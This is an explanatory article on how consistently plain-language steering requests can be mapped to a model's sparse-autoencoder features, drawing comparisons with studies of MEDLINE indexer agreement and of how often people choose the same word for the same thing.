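# How reliably plain-language behavior requests can be translated into selections of a model's internal features

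## From a plain-language request to a set of model features

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People usually change how it behaves by giving it instructions. Researchers can also find patterns in the numbers the model computes and strengthen or weaken them while it writes. Some tools combine the two approaches. The user types a request, such as "be more encouraging to beginners", and a pipeline (a fixed series of automated steps) decides which patterns to change. Auto Steer, from the interpretability company Goodfire, was one such tool.

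The reliability of a pipeline like this depends on how often it picks patterns that produce the behavior the user wanted, and how often it would pick the same patterns again, on a second run or for a second user who wanted the same thing. Both are hard to understand without some idea of what the patterns are.

### Features and dictionaries

Inside the model, each token has a list of numbers that every layer of the network updates in turn. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the list holds 4,096 numbers and can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Much of interpretability, the study of how these networks work internally, rests on the hypothesis that meaningful concepts correspond to directions in that space. A feature is one such direction, along which the model's activity tends to be high for a recognizable kind of content. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and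 colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese or Russian, and on images of the bridge.

Individual numbers in the list are a poor guide to concepts because each typically varies with several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Separating the concepts requires a second, much smaller network called a sparse autoencoder.

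A sparse autoencoder takes the model's activity x at one layer, turns it into a far longer list z, and tries to rebuild x from z. It has two halves:

Encoder: z = σ(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. Each entry of z is the activity of one feature, and x̂ is the attempted copy of x. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the nonzero entries of z. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Either way, z is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the intuition that a body of text touches on many concepts but any one sentence touches on very few, so a good description of the sentence should need only a few entries.

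The decoder computes x̂ as c plus a weighted sum of the columns of D. Each feature's column is its direction, d. The encoder also has weights for each feature, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* why those weights shouldn't be used as the feature's direction. The encoder only has to detect the feature, and weights that are good for detection can also reflect other signals, whereas the decoder has to produce the feature's contribution to x̂.

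A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features, with only 50 or 100 features active on any token. Each dictionary covers a single layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 of them with about 64,000 features each, or more than two million features in total. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had 34 million features for one layer of Claude, although about 65% of those were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, but the dictionaries did not capture the sizable remainder.

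### How features get their labels

Training produces each feature as a numbered column with no name. People can't review millions of them, so a language model writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran ten million tokens of text through the model under study and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed a second model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and asked what the excerpts had in common. The second model's answer became the feature's label. To score the label, they gave it to a model along with other excerpts and had the model guess which ones activate the feature. They estimated that labeling costs $200 per million features.

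Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly are specific but miss its weaker activations, while labels based on excerpts spread evenly across activation strengths can be too broad to be informative.

Labels pose a deeper problem for anyone who wants to change behavior because they describe the text going into the model. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Goodfire had a similar problem with a public demo in September 2024. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, many of the most influential features are active on punctuation and on the special tokens that structure a chat, and the labeling model tends to describe the punctuation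 instead of the information stored there. Goodfire also suspected that features for responding in a certain style are among those found on special tokens. If so, a request about tone needs features whose labels are among the least reliable.

### Steering

To steer with a feature, one adds its direction to the model's activity and lets the remaining layers carry on from the result:

x′ = x + αd

The steering strength α raises the feature when positive and lowers it when negative. Many researchers use a variant called clamping. They fix the feature's activity at a chosen value α, decode, and add back the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the feature's activity was z before, the result is x′ = x + (α − z)d. This still shifts x along d, but the shift is smaller where the feature was already active. Neither method changes the model's weights.

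*Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen model that slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features by their activity on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. This was a very favorable case, since Chinese text is unmistakable and the researchers already had a faulty answer to examine.

### Four steps from the request to the behavior

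"Be more encouraging to beginners" is harder. Four things have to go right, and each can go wrong in its own way.

The pipeline first has to determine what the user means. Encouraging a beginner could mean praising the work, reassuring someone after a mistake, or explaining things more slowly. A plausible error is to settle on praise when a beginner with broken code needs something else. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophantic praise, and when they clamped it to five times its maximum, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" that they were "an unmatched genius". The words "to beginners" are also easy to lose at this point, because plain steering is unconditional. In the procedure Jørgensen and Hansen use, for instance, the change applies at every token, so an expert would get the same treatment.

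The next step is to match the concept to a feature. Suppose the pipeline has correctly settled on warm, sincere encouragement. It now has to find that feature in the dictionary and distinguish it from similar ones. Claude's dictionaries have a feature for "yeah, me too" empathy and another for sarcastic praise, whose top examples include a remark that someone's massive intellect is wasted on a web forum. Sarcastic praise shares most of its vocabulary with sincere praise, so a pipeline that matches on words could easily pick the sarcastic feature.

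The third step is from feature to effect. Raising a feature may do almost nothing, even when the feature really is active on encouraging text. Goodfire reported that some features are easy to steer with while others that look very similar have little or no effect. It guessed that the model spreads some features over several layers. An autoencoder trained at one layer would then capture only part of such a feature, and later layers would still compute the rest. Separate evidence addresses how often a label fails to predict the effect of steering.

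The last step is to choose the strength. A setting that is too weak changes nothing, and one that is too strong turns every answer into a pep talk without any actual help. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. A setting that suits one feature may not suit another. Twice the maximum was enough for a feature for inner conflict to change Claude's answer, while the praise example above used five times. Jørgensen and Hansen saw no reason to expect one strength to work for every feature, so they tried 20 strengths on each feature they tested and chose the best for each.

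The process ends with a feature selection, which is a set of features, each with a strength. Small error rates compound across the steps. If each step independently succeeded nine times in ten, the whole chain would succeed only about two times in three. Mapping error is the part of this error that comes from choosing features that don't produce the requested behavior or missing available ones that would. Consistency is the overlap between two selections made independently for the same request.

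### Labeling a feature is not the same as finding one

Translating a request into features means starting with a concept and looking for the feature that represents it. Labeling means starting with a feature and working out what concept it stands for. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a paper on image generators, calls these directions concept → feature and feature → concept. Someone can be good at labeling features and still do badly at finding the right ones for a request.

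One reason is that a requested concept may have no feature of its own, even though every active feature can be given some kind of label. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts are the least likely to have a feature. They estimate that a dictionary needs around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A concept can also be split across several features. A single "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. "Encouragement" may well be split in the same way, in which case there is no single correct feature to select.

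The tests also differ in difficulty. In the stricter of Goodfire's two tests of its labels, a language model saw a label and four excerpts and had to pick the excerpt that activated the feature. The wrong excerpts came from similar features, which made the choice harder. But the model had only four options, whereas a pipeline that starts from a concept has to choose among tens of thousands of features.

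A label can correctly describe every text on which a feature is active even if the feature is inactive on most texts that fit the label. Templeton and colleagues could measure specificity, or how well the label fits the texts that activate the feature, fairly well. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, or how reliably the feature is active on texts that fit the label, partly because it is hard to produce unbiased examples of a concept. One of their features was active on misspelled variables, division by zero and other errors in code, but not on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. Someone looking for a feature for "mistakes" would find this one and get only part of what they wanted.

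*Qwen-Scope* describes two ways people find features for a concept. They can write one set of texts that show the concept and another set that don't, then see which features differ most in activity between the two. Or they can look through labels that a language model has already written for the features. The first way doesn't depend on labels, but it can turn up features unrelated to the concept. Templeton and colleagues note that the most active features on a prompt are often about syntax or punctuation, and they had to use further prompts to filter these out.

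Peng and colleagues see a pattern in the results from sparse autoencoders, which have been disappointing on tasks that act on a concept known beforehand and encouraging on tasks that use the dictionary to discover unknown concepts. Steering falls into the weaker group because the request names its concept at the outset, although Peng and colleagues add that results on known concepts have been improving. Baker proposes judging a feature by whether it can be used to add the concept to an output that lacks it and remove the concept from one that has it, a standard that fits steering well.

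### Why indexing is a fair comparison

Librarians have done something like this for a long time. An indexer reads an article, decides what it is about, and records that with terms from a fixed list so that others can find it. The US National Library of Medicine teaches this as two steps, ascertaining the subjects and then translating them into a controlled vocabulary. These correspond closely to the steps from request to concept and from concept to feature. In both cases, someone can express a meaning only by choosing from a long list they did not write. The lists are also similar in size. The 2026 edition of the library's Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) has 31,110 headings, according to Cultural Cartography, a site that documents the list as a dataset, and the smallest Qwen dictionaries have about 32,000 features.

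Most of the indexing literature deals with translating subjects into terms and gives no precise rules for the first step, finding the subjects, according to *Subject analysis* (1993), an article in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO). The comparison with indexing needs some care, since an indexer has a whole article to work from and the pipeline has only five words. ISO, the international standards body, suggested in its 1985 standard for indexers that the method might also help with translating users' enquiries into index terms, but warned that the tasks are "analogous" and not identical.

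Two larger differences affect how far the human results carry over. People designed the headings for other people. When the National Library of Medicine adds one, it considers whether existing headings already cover the literature, and it usually adopts the wording most common among authors writing in English, according to its *Introduction to MeSH*. The features instead come from training, which rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries, regardless of whether a person can make sense of the result. They include near-duplicates that an editor would remove, which Goodfire calls "echo" features because they are active on similar inputs. All else equal, this should make the pipeline's choice harder than the indexer's.

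The other difference, which favors the pipeline, is that a feature selection can be tested within minutes by running the model with and without it and comparing the answers. An indexer who picks a doubtful heading may never find out, and researchers who want to check the work often have little to go on except whether a second indexer would have agreed. Agreement between runs of a pipeline therefore means something slightly different from agreement between indexers. Two runs might pick different near-duplicates of the same feature, score zero for consistency, and still give the beginner equally encouraging replies.

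## How often two indexers give the same article the same terms

The most useful evidence on agreement between indexers comes from 42 journal issues that the National Library of Medicine accidentally indexed twice for MEDLINE, its database of biomedical articles. Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, found the duplicates, which gave them 760 articles with two sets of terms each. The indexers didn't know that anyone would compare their work. People tend to behave differently when they know they are being studied, and Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, count this among the reasons indexing studies are hard to compare.

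### Two ways to score a pair of lists

Suppose one indexer assigns a terms, the other assigns b, and c terms appear on both lists. Hooper's measure, which Funk and Reid used, divides the shared terms by all the distinct terms on the two lists:

H = c / (a + b − c)

Rolling's measure divides twice the shared terms by the combined length of the lists:

R = 2c / (a + b)

If two indexers each assign ten terms to an article and four match, their lists contain 16 distinct terms. Hooper's measure (H) gives 4/16, or 25%, and Rolling's (R) gives 8/20, or 40%. The two are related by R = 2H / (1 + H), so Rolling's is always higher unless the lists are identical or share nothing. A consistency percentage therefore means little unless the formula is known.

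For a single pair of lists, Rolling's measure equals F1, the score researchers usually report when they compare a program's list with a human's. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the program's terms that the human also chose) and recall (the share of the human's terms that the program also chose). Both measures equal 2c / (a + b), where a and b are the numbers of terms in the two lists and c is the number of terms they share. Scores for software and scores for people can therefore go on one scale. The formula does not correct for matches that happen by chance.

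Both formulas give one number for the pair of indexers, which can hide a difference in the length of their lists. *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa* (Iivonen, 1993), a Finnish article on how to calculate consistency, gives an example in which one indexer used three terms and another used the same three plus two more. Hooper's measure gives 60%. Dividing the number of shared terms by the number each indexer used gives two scores instead, 100% for the shorter list and 60% for the longer one. The distinction matters for feature selections because a pipeline that adds two unnecessary features makes a different mistake from one that picks the wrong three.

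### Agreement by type of term

Funk and Reid's pairs of indexers agreed on about 55% of headings overall, but agreement varied a lot by type of term. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) compared the 1983 results with those of the Medical Text Indexer, software the library was using to suggest terms to its indexers. All the figures use Hooper's measure.

| Type of term | Two human indexers, 1983 | Software and a human indexer, 2014 |
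|---|---|---|
| Checktags | 74.7% | 62.0% |
| Geographic terms | 56.6% | 41.5% |
| Main headings (all others) | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| All headings together | 55.4% | 40.9% |

Checktags are a small group of headings, for things like species, sex and age group, that the indexer has to consider for every article. Because so many medical articles are about humans, indexers would agree on some checktags anyway. For main headings, such as "Lung", the indexer chooses from the rest of the vocabulary. At 48%, two lists of ten main headings would have six or seven in common. This figure is the better comparison for feature selection, because a pipeline has no small group of features to consider each time and has to pick every feature from the full dictionary.

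Indexers agreed more on an article's central topics than on its peripheral ones. The library's instructions may explain the difference, since Mork and colleagues describe the indexer's job as covering the central concepts and every other topic that the article discusses "to a significant extent". Two careful readers will rarely disagree that an article is mainly about lung cancer, but they can easily disagree about whether two paragraphs on the cost of treatment are significant. Similarly, two selections of features for a request like "be more encouraging to beginners" would probably agree more on encouragement, which is central, than on peripheral qualities like patience or simpler vocabulary.

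Agreement fell when Funk and Reid counted subheadings too. A subheading narrows a main heading, so "Lung/abnormalities" marks an article about abnormalities of the lung. By 2015 there were 83 subheadings. A combination matches only if both the heading and the subheading match. If two indexers agreed on a heading 60% of the time, and on its subheading in 70% of those cases, they would agree on the full combination only 42% of the time. Funk and Reid also found more agreement on "floating" subheadings, which they compared without regard to the heading, than on attached ones. Counting strength can similarly reduce agreement between feature selections. If two pipelines both raise a feature for warmth, one slightly and the other a lot, they agree only if strength is ignored.

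Agreement also varied by subject. Terms for anatomy, organisms, and chemicals and drugs appeared more often than expected in articles with high agreement, while terms for techniques, psychology and health care appeared more often in articles with low agreement. Requests about a model's manner are closer to psychology than to anatomy, though that is only an analogy. The article's length, its language and the priority the library gave the journal had no effect.

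These results came from highly trained indexers who used a good indexing vocabulary under strict quality control. Funk and Reid thought MEDLINE was probably the state of the art in manual indexing.

### Other databases and other vocabularies

Figures from other studies are mostly lower and vary widely. Iivonen reports that average agreement ran from 4% to 82% across the studies in one review and from 12.6% to 65% in another, with most studies at around 30% to 40%. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva give a range of roughly 10% to 60% for the work they cite, which includes a comparison of 60 duplicate records in the psychology database PsycINFO. Much of the variation comes from differences in method. Researchers have used different formulas, tested novices or experts, and worked with whole books or short abstracts, and some have given credit for near matches.

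Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing Consistency*, compared how two agricultural databases, one American and one British, had indexed the same 236 journal articles from 1986 using the same thesaurus of 48,000 terms. Agreement by Rolling's formula was 24% for articles from an agronomy journal and 45% for articles from an animal nutrition journal. By Hooper's formula, the figures would be about 13% and 29%, well below MEDLINE's.

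The gap between the two journals came mostly from the length of the term lists. The databases shared a similar number of terms per article, 2.2 for agronomy and 2.6 for nutrition. But they gave the agronomy articles about nine terms each and the nutrition articles fewer than six, so the agronomy lists had far more unmatched terms. Similarly, a pipeline that returns 20 features for a request will probably score lower than one that returns three, even if both find the same few good ones.

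Near-synonyms caused many of the remaining mismatches. One database used "planting date" where the other used "sowing date", and "crop density" where the other used "plant density". For plants in cold weather, the American indexers used "winter hardiness" on one article where the British used "cold resistance". On another article, the Americans used "cold stress" and the British used "winter hardiness". The level of detail also varied, as when the British database gave one article the collective term "rumen gases" and the American one listed the three gases separately. Reich and Biever concluded that consistency gets harder to achieve as a vocabulary becomes more specific. This is a problem for very large feature dictionaries, where a single broad feature can split into many narrow ones.

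Indexers agreed most, on average, when using the least detailed of three vocabularies that Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva built for library science: a plain list of terms with their synonyms, a thesaurus that also showed how the terms relate to one another, and the same thesaurus with a definition for every term. Sixty-three people, mostly students, each used one vocabulary to index three abstracts. Average agreement was 39.5% with the plain list, 27.7% with the thesaurus and 29.8% with the definitions. The nine professionals reached 55.7% with the list but only 23.7% with the definitions, although with three people per vocabulary that difference could easily be noise. An earlier study of novices also found that definitions did not raise agreement in general. Longer feature labels may help a pipeline choose correctly, but these results give little reason to expect them to make its choices more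 uniform.

### Same concept, different term

Much of this disagreement is about wording. Iivonen gives the example of four indexers assigning terms to a book on industrial disputes at a Finnish company's paper mills. The first chose "strikes", "Finland" and "wood-processing industry". The second chose "Finland", "industrial action", "paper industry", "strikes" and "industrial democracy". The third chose "industrial action", "paper industry" and "industrial democracy", and the fourth chose "labor disputes" and "trade union movement". Average agreement between pairs is 15.6% on Hooper's measure. But all four had noticed that the book was about conflict between workers and employers. If strikes, industrial action and labor disputes count as one concept, and the two industries as another, agreement rises to 45%.

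In Iivonen's own earlier research, indexers also agreed considerably more on which concepts to index than on which terms to use for them. In the steps from request to behavior, this corresponds to people agreeing more on what a request means than on which entry matches that meaning.

The size of the improvement depends on what counts as the same concept, and Iivonen insists that researchers state their rule. A strict rule merges only synonyms, a looser one also merges broader and narrower terms, and the loosest also merges merely associated terms. One pair of researchers counted "medical education" and "medical services" as one concept because the two almost certainly referred to the same thing in the journals they studied. Iivonen points out that a rule like that could merge "women managers" with "women drivers" in a women's studies database. The equivalent mistake with features would be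 to merge sincere and sarcastic praise because both are about praise.

The example also shows how much one unusual list can affect an average. The fourth indexer shared no terms with anyone, and without that list average agreement would have been 31.1%. Requiring every indexer to agree is an even stricter test. When ten Finnish indexers each indexed the same ten works, they used 167 different terms, and all ten used only three of them. Ten runs of a pipeline could score very low on this test even if most pairs of runs agreed fairly well.

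Searchers' work is closer to the pipeline's than indexers' work is, because searchers start from someone's request. In the studies Iivonen reviews, searchers working from the same request agreed on 27% to 64% of their terms, with more agreement on easy requests than on difficult ones. In one set of studies, the search results overlapped by only 17% on average, and differences in the terms did not explain the differences in the results. Agreement on the choice was separate from agreement on the outcome, as it is with near-duplicate features.

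### One indexer on two occasions

Running a pipeline twice on the same request is like asking one person to do the same job again. *A study of indexer consistency* (Hurwitz, 1969) compared how well indexers agreed with their own earlier work and with each other. Indexers re-indexed chapters they had indexed four to six months before, and a second indexer with similar background and experience re-indexed chapters of a colleague's book. The delay matters because an indexer who repeats the work the same day may remember the first set of terms. Iivonen's research used a one-month gap and found that indexers agreed with themselves clearly more than with each other, on both terms and concepts.

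Much of the disagreement between indexers therefore comes from stable personal habits. An indexer who prefers "strikes" to "industrial action" in March will probably still prefer it in April. The comparison with software is weak here, because a pipeline's output would vary between runs only if some step were random, such as a language model sampling its words. Even if every rerun gave the same result, the pipeline might still give different answers to two users who word the same request differently.

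### Software trained on human indexing

The Medical Text Indexer was introduced in 2002 as an optional aid for indexers. By 2014 they were consulting it for 62% of articles. Its lists of terms agreed with theirs at 41% on Hooper's measure, compared with 55% between two people in 1983. Agreement was 54% for journals on which the software did especially well, but for those journals a human corrected the software's list instead of starting from scratch. Because the two lists were not independent, the higher figure is not evidence that the software agreed with indexers as well as they agreed with each other.

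The library automated all MEDLINE indexing in 2022. According to *MEDLINE Indexing Update* (Sticco, 2024), this cut the delay from between one and three months to one day. The software used a dictionary of trigger phrases and hand-written rules. In April 2024 the library replaced it with MTIX, a neural network trained on millions of MEDLINE records from 2007 to 2022. MTIX uses the title, abstract, journal name and dates, but not the full text, which human indexers had.

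NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) compares software with human indexing on a sample of about 40,000 records, and reports an F1 of 74% for the new software and 58% for its predecessor. An F1 of 74% corresponds to roughly 59% on Hooper's measure, slightly above the 55% that Funk and Reid found between two people. The comparison is loose because the 74% includes publication types such as "clinical trial", where the software does very well, and because the vocabulary has changed a great deal since 1983. Still, software now seems to match a human indexer about as closely as another human would. A network trained on the work of many indexers tends to reproduce their common habits, so comparing it with one person involves only that person's quirks, while comparing two people involves both sets.

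A score of this kind uses one indexer's list as the answer key, so any sensible term that the indexer left out counts as an error. Tests by outside librarians avoid this problem. In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts and may compromise literature* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025), pairs of librarians wrote down the main concepts of 711 articles before looking at the terms the older, rule-based software had assigned. The indexing was deficient for 47% of the articles, and for 43% it left out a significant concept. An article on chronic urticaria, abbreviated CU, received the heading "Copper". *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* (Amar-Zifkin and Landry, 2026), presented in June 2026, describes plans to repeat the test on MTIX, but the results are not yet available.

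On the narrower question of whether a study of people gets the heading "Humans", MTIX has been more accurate than human indexers. Medical reviewers often use a standard search filter to remove animal studies, and it can wrongly remove a human study that lacks this heading. Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026), in *Still a filtering failure?*, checked 2,285 MTIX-indexed records that the filter had removed and found that 25, or 1.1%, were human studies. The rate in their earlier work was 4.2% for the rule-based software and 2.2% for human indexers. They add that MTIX does less well on terms that human indexers had used inconsistently, because it was trained on those indexers' work.

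Human staff still review about a third of the automatically indexed articles. In *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 publications and concluded that MTIX is not yet fully equivalent to human indexing. In *Characterizing curation*, Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026) followed 25,439 new records to see what the staff change. Staff later reviewed 1,084 of these and altered the headings in 23%. They indexed another 110 by hand and altered the headings in every one. Askin and colleagues note that the library tells reviewers to leave a term in place unless they are sure it is wrong, so the 23% does not show that the error rate is low.

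Even this software needs retraining whenever the vocabulary changes. NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026) warned that MTIX would go on assigning some 2025 headings for two to three months while it learned the 2026 ones. A steering pipeline would face the equivalent change with a newly trained dictionary, in which every feature may be different. A new pipeline also lacks a starting archive like MEDLINE's, in which people had already matched millions of articles to terms.

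### Consistent and wrong

William Cooper objected in 1969 that indexers can agree with each other and still index badly. Rolling also discussed the relation between consistency and quality in 1981. Iivonen illustrates the point with two ice fishermen who behave with perfect consistency, ignoring the same warnings and setting out from the same cove at the same time, and who both fall through the ice.

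Software can index consistently and still be wrong, since it can repeat one error across any number of articles. In *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, Wilson (2025) examined 1,705 records that automatic indexing had given the heading "Malus", the genus of the apple tree, and found that 135 used "apple" only as a figure of speech or as part of a name. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* cites a higher error rate for "Overdiagnosis", where 26.8% of articles were really about something else, such as misdiagnosis or false positives. Similarly, a pipeline that always matched "encouraging" to the same badly labeled feature would be perfectly consistent but make a mapping error every time.

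Funk and Reid argued that no single way of indexing an article is correct, so nobody can measure quality directly, but consistency at least measures reliability. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues agree that there may be many acceptable lists of terms, but they argue that every list should include the article's essential topics, and that a reader can check whether it does.

A stronger reply is that low agreement limits quality, even though high agreement guarantees nothing. The disagreement between two lists, 1 − H, behaves like a distance, so going from one list to the other through a third is never shorter than going directly. If the third list is the correct one, Funk and Reid's indexers, who were about 0.52 apart on main headings, must have been at least 0.26 away from it on average. They therefore matched it by at most 74% on average, a limit that can be calculated without knowing what the correct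 list was.

The argument works only if there is one correct list. "Planting date" and "sowing date" may both be right, so two indexers can share no terms without either making a mistake. Near-duplicate features cause the same problem. Scoring agreement by concept removes much of it, provided researchers decide which features count as the same before they look at the selections.

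## How often two people choose the same word for the same thing

An indexer has to choose from a fixed list of terms, but someone typing a request into a steering tool can use any words. In the early 1980s, George Furnas, Thomas Landauer, Louis Gomez and Susan Dumais, four psychologists at Bell Laboratories, measured how often people pick the same word when nothing restricts them. They wanted to find out how well a computer could interpret what an untrained user meant. They published their first results in *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983), a special issue of the Bell System Technical Journal. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) gave the difficulty its usual name. People use so many different words for one thing that a newcomer's word is often not the one the system recognizes.

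### Who named what

The 1983 data cover four domains. For text editing, 48 secretarial and high school students wrote instructions telling another typist how to make the corrections marked on a page, and the researchers kept the main verb of each instruction. For common objects, 337 students at New York University described 50 things, such as a calculator or a raisin, so that a person or a computer could guess them, and the researchers kept the first meaningful word. Thirty New Jersey homemakers gave categories for 64 items on a swap-and-sale bulletin board. For 188 recipes, 24 cooks, from novices to people who taught cooking classes, gave index words, and the researchers used the first word each cook gave for a recipe.

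Two people chose the same word between 7% and 18% of the time. In 1987 the team reported on five domains, and the rate was below 20% in each.

These figures are on the same scale as the indexing results. When each person gives only one word, Hooper's and Rolling's measures both equal 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, so the average of either measure over many pairs is the probability of a match. MEDLINE's indexers, who were trained and used a fixed vocabulary, reached 48% consistency on main headings.

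The editing task included two examples of each kind of correction, and even the same person used the same verb for both only 34% of the time, compared with 8% for two different people. Designers of steering tools should therefore expect one user to word the same request differently on different days.

### The agreement formula

Suppose a share p₁ of people use one word for a thing, a share p₂ use another, and so on. The chance that two people chosen at random both use the first word is p₁ × p₁. Adding up the chances for all the words gives the probability that the two people agree:

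A = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

As an invented example, imagine asking people for one word to describe how a model should treat beginners. Thirty percent say "encouraging", 20% "supportive", 15% "friendly", 10% "kind" and 10% "patient". The other 15% are spread evenly over 15 more words. Then

A = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 15 × 0.0001 = 0.174

so two people agree about 17% of the time.

A designer who can store only one word would want to know what share of users the best word would reach. In the example it is 30%, the share who say "encouraging". The best word's share always lies between A, the chance that two people choose the same word, and the square root of A, which are 17% and 42% here. It can't exceed the square root because A is the sum of every word's squared share, and the best word's square is only one term in that sum. A researcher who knows only how often people agree can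 therefore work out a ceiling for the best single word. If agreement is below 20%, no word can reach more than 45% of users.

Squaring the observed shares overestimates agreement because it counts each answer as agreeing with itself. The Bell team corrected for this by summing nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) over all words and dividing by N(N − 1), where nᵢ is the number of people, out of N, who used word i. The same calculation would work for repeated runs of a pipeline that returns a single feature.

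### One designer's word and many people's words

Furnas and colleagues used their tables of answers to simulate different ways of naming things in a computer system. In the simplest, a designer gives each object the first name that comes to mind, and the user has to type that name. The simulation drew both words at random from people's answers, so its success rate is the probability that two people choose the same word. In 1987, they summarized the result as a failure rate of 80% to 90% in many common situations.

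The table shows how much better a system does if the designer collects data first and stores the most popular word, or the three most popular. The lower figure in each range comes from choosing words using half the answers and testing them on the other half. The higher figure uses the same answers for both steps, which inflates the result.

| What people named | One person's word | Most popular word | Three most popular words |
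|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, grouped into 5 operations | 7% | 15–16% | 37–38% |
| Editing, 25 separate kinds | 11% | 19–22% | 42–49% |
| Common objects | 12% | 26–28% | 42–48% |
| Swap-and-sale items | 14% | 26–34% | 45–59% |
| Recipes | 18% | 31–36% | 58–67% |

Choosing the best word roughly doubles the success rate, but the system still fails most of the time. Expertise didn't help. Expert cooks choosing words for other experts agreed 11% of the time, while novices choosing for novices agreed 32% of the time. Professional programmers had done no better when they named the commands in a text editor popular at Bell Laboratories. For 24 of the 25 kinds of edit, the editor's command was not the word people used most, and people said "omit" where a programmer would say "delete".

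Landauer found that even arbitrary command names did little harm to people starting out on a small text editor. Users can learn a small set of commands, but they won't learn the names of 32,000 features.

Storing more names, or aliases, for each object helps less with each name added, because a few words are very common and many are rare. Even 15 names per object covered only 60% to 80% of the words people used for the common objects. Furnas and colleagues' best system, which they called unlimited aliasing, records every word anyone uses and how often people meant each object by it. When a user types a word, the system offers a short menu of the objects people most often meant. With three guesses out of 50, it would find the intended common object 58% to 88% of the time, compared with 12% for a single word chosen by a designer.

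Experiments with real users support this. Gomez, Lochbaum and Landauer (1990) found that people searching a simple keyword system were markedly more successful when each object had many more names. Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984) had 67 novices do email tasks by typing whatever commands seemed natural, while a hidden operator translated the ones the software didn't understand. After each round, the researchers changed the software to accept what people had typed. The first version could recognize 7% of all the commands, and the last could recognize 76%. A third of the commands depended on the three most common synonyms, and only 5% on the fourth and fifth. Much of the remaining gain came from accepting different ways to identify a message, such as by its sender or title.

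### What aliases cost

The more words a system accepts, the more often one word refers to several objects. In the editing data, people used "change" 60 times for replacing text, 41 times for transposing it, 30 times each for inserting and moving it, and 22 times for deleting it. A system that always took "change" to mean "replace" would be right about a third of the time. People used "reverse" only 27 times, always for transposing. Across all the domains, rarer words tended to be slightly more precise.

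This problem is worse when the objects are more alike. Two people who used the same word for a swap-and-sale item meant the same item 62% of the time, compared with 13% for recipes, where one word can fit dozens of dishes. The table above doesn't show this problem because it counts a success whenever the intended object is among those with the typed name, however many there are. When the simulated system had every word stored but could offer only three recipes, it included the right one 26% to 46% of the time.

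Names work less often when no two objects can share one. Under that rule, the success rate of the best names the researchers could find for recipes fell from 31% to 11%. A dictionary of features resembles the recipes more than the swap-and-sale list because it contains so many near-duplicates.

In a follow-up to the common-objects study, 25 people read the students' full descriptions, which averaged eight words, and guessed the object correctly about 80% of the time without seeing a list of possibilities. Nearly all the single-word simulations did worse. Requests to a steering tool are also usually phrases or sentences, so the 7% to 18% figures are too low for a pipeline that can use the whole request.

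### What meaning-based search fixes

The simulated systems could match a word only if someone had used it before. Many current search tools avoid this limit by using text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and the network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The tool computes an embedding for the query and returns the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to it. A search for "erase" can then return "delete" even if nobody has listed them as synonyms.

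In *FOTO*, Tohfa and Villaescusa-Navarro (2026) tested how much a query's wording still matters with their tool, which searches 482,750 figure captions from astronomy papers. For each of 500 target figures, a language model wrote five queries in different styles. Terse queries used standard jargon, casual ones sounded like a question to a colleague, and notation ones relied on symbols. Vague queries described the figure correctly but left out names and exact quantities.

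| Style of query | Target ranked first | Target in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 53% | 80% |
| Terse | 44% | 80% |
| Casual | 33% | 68% |
| Notation | 34% | 63% |
| Vague | 10% | 40% |

Rewording a specific query makes the search results moderately worse, but making the query vague worsens them far more. In one case of rewording, a figure about the Taurid meteors ranked first for the terse query and 32nd for the query written in symbols.

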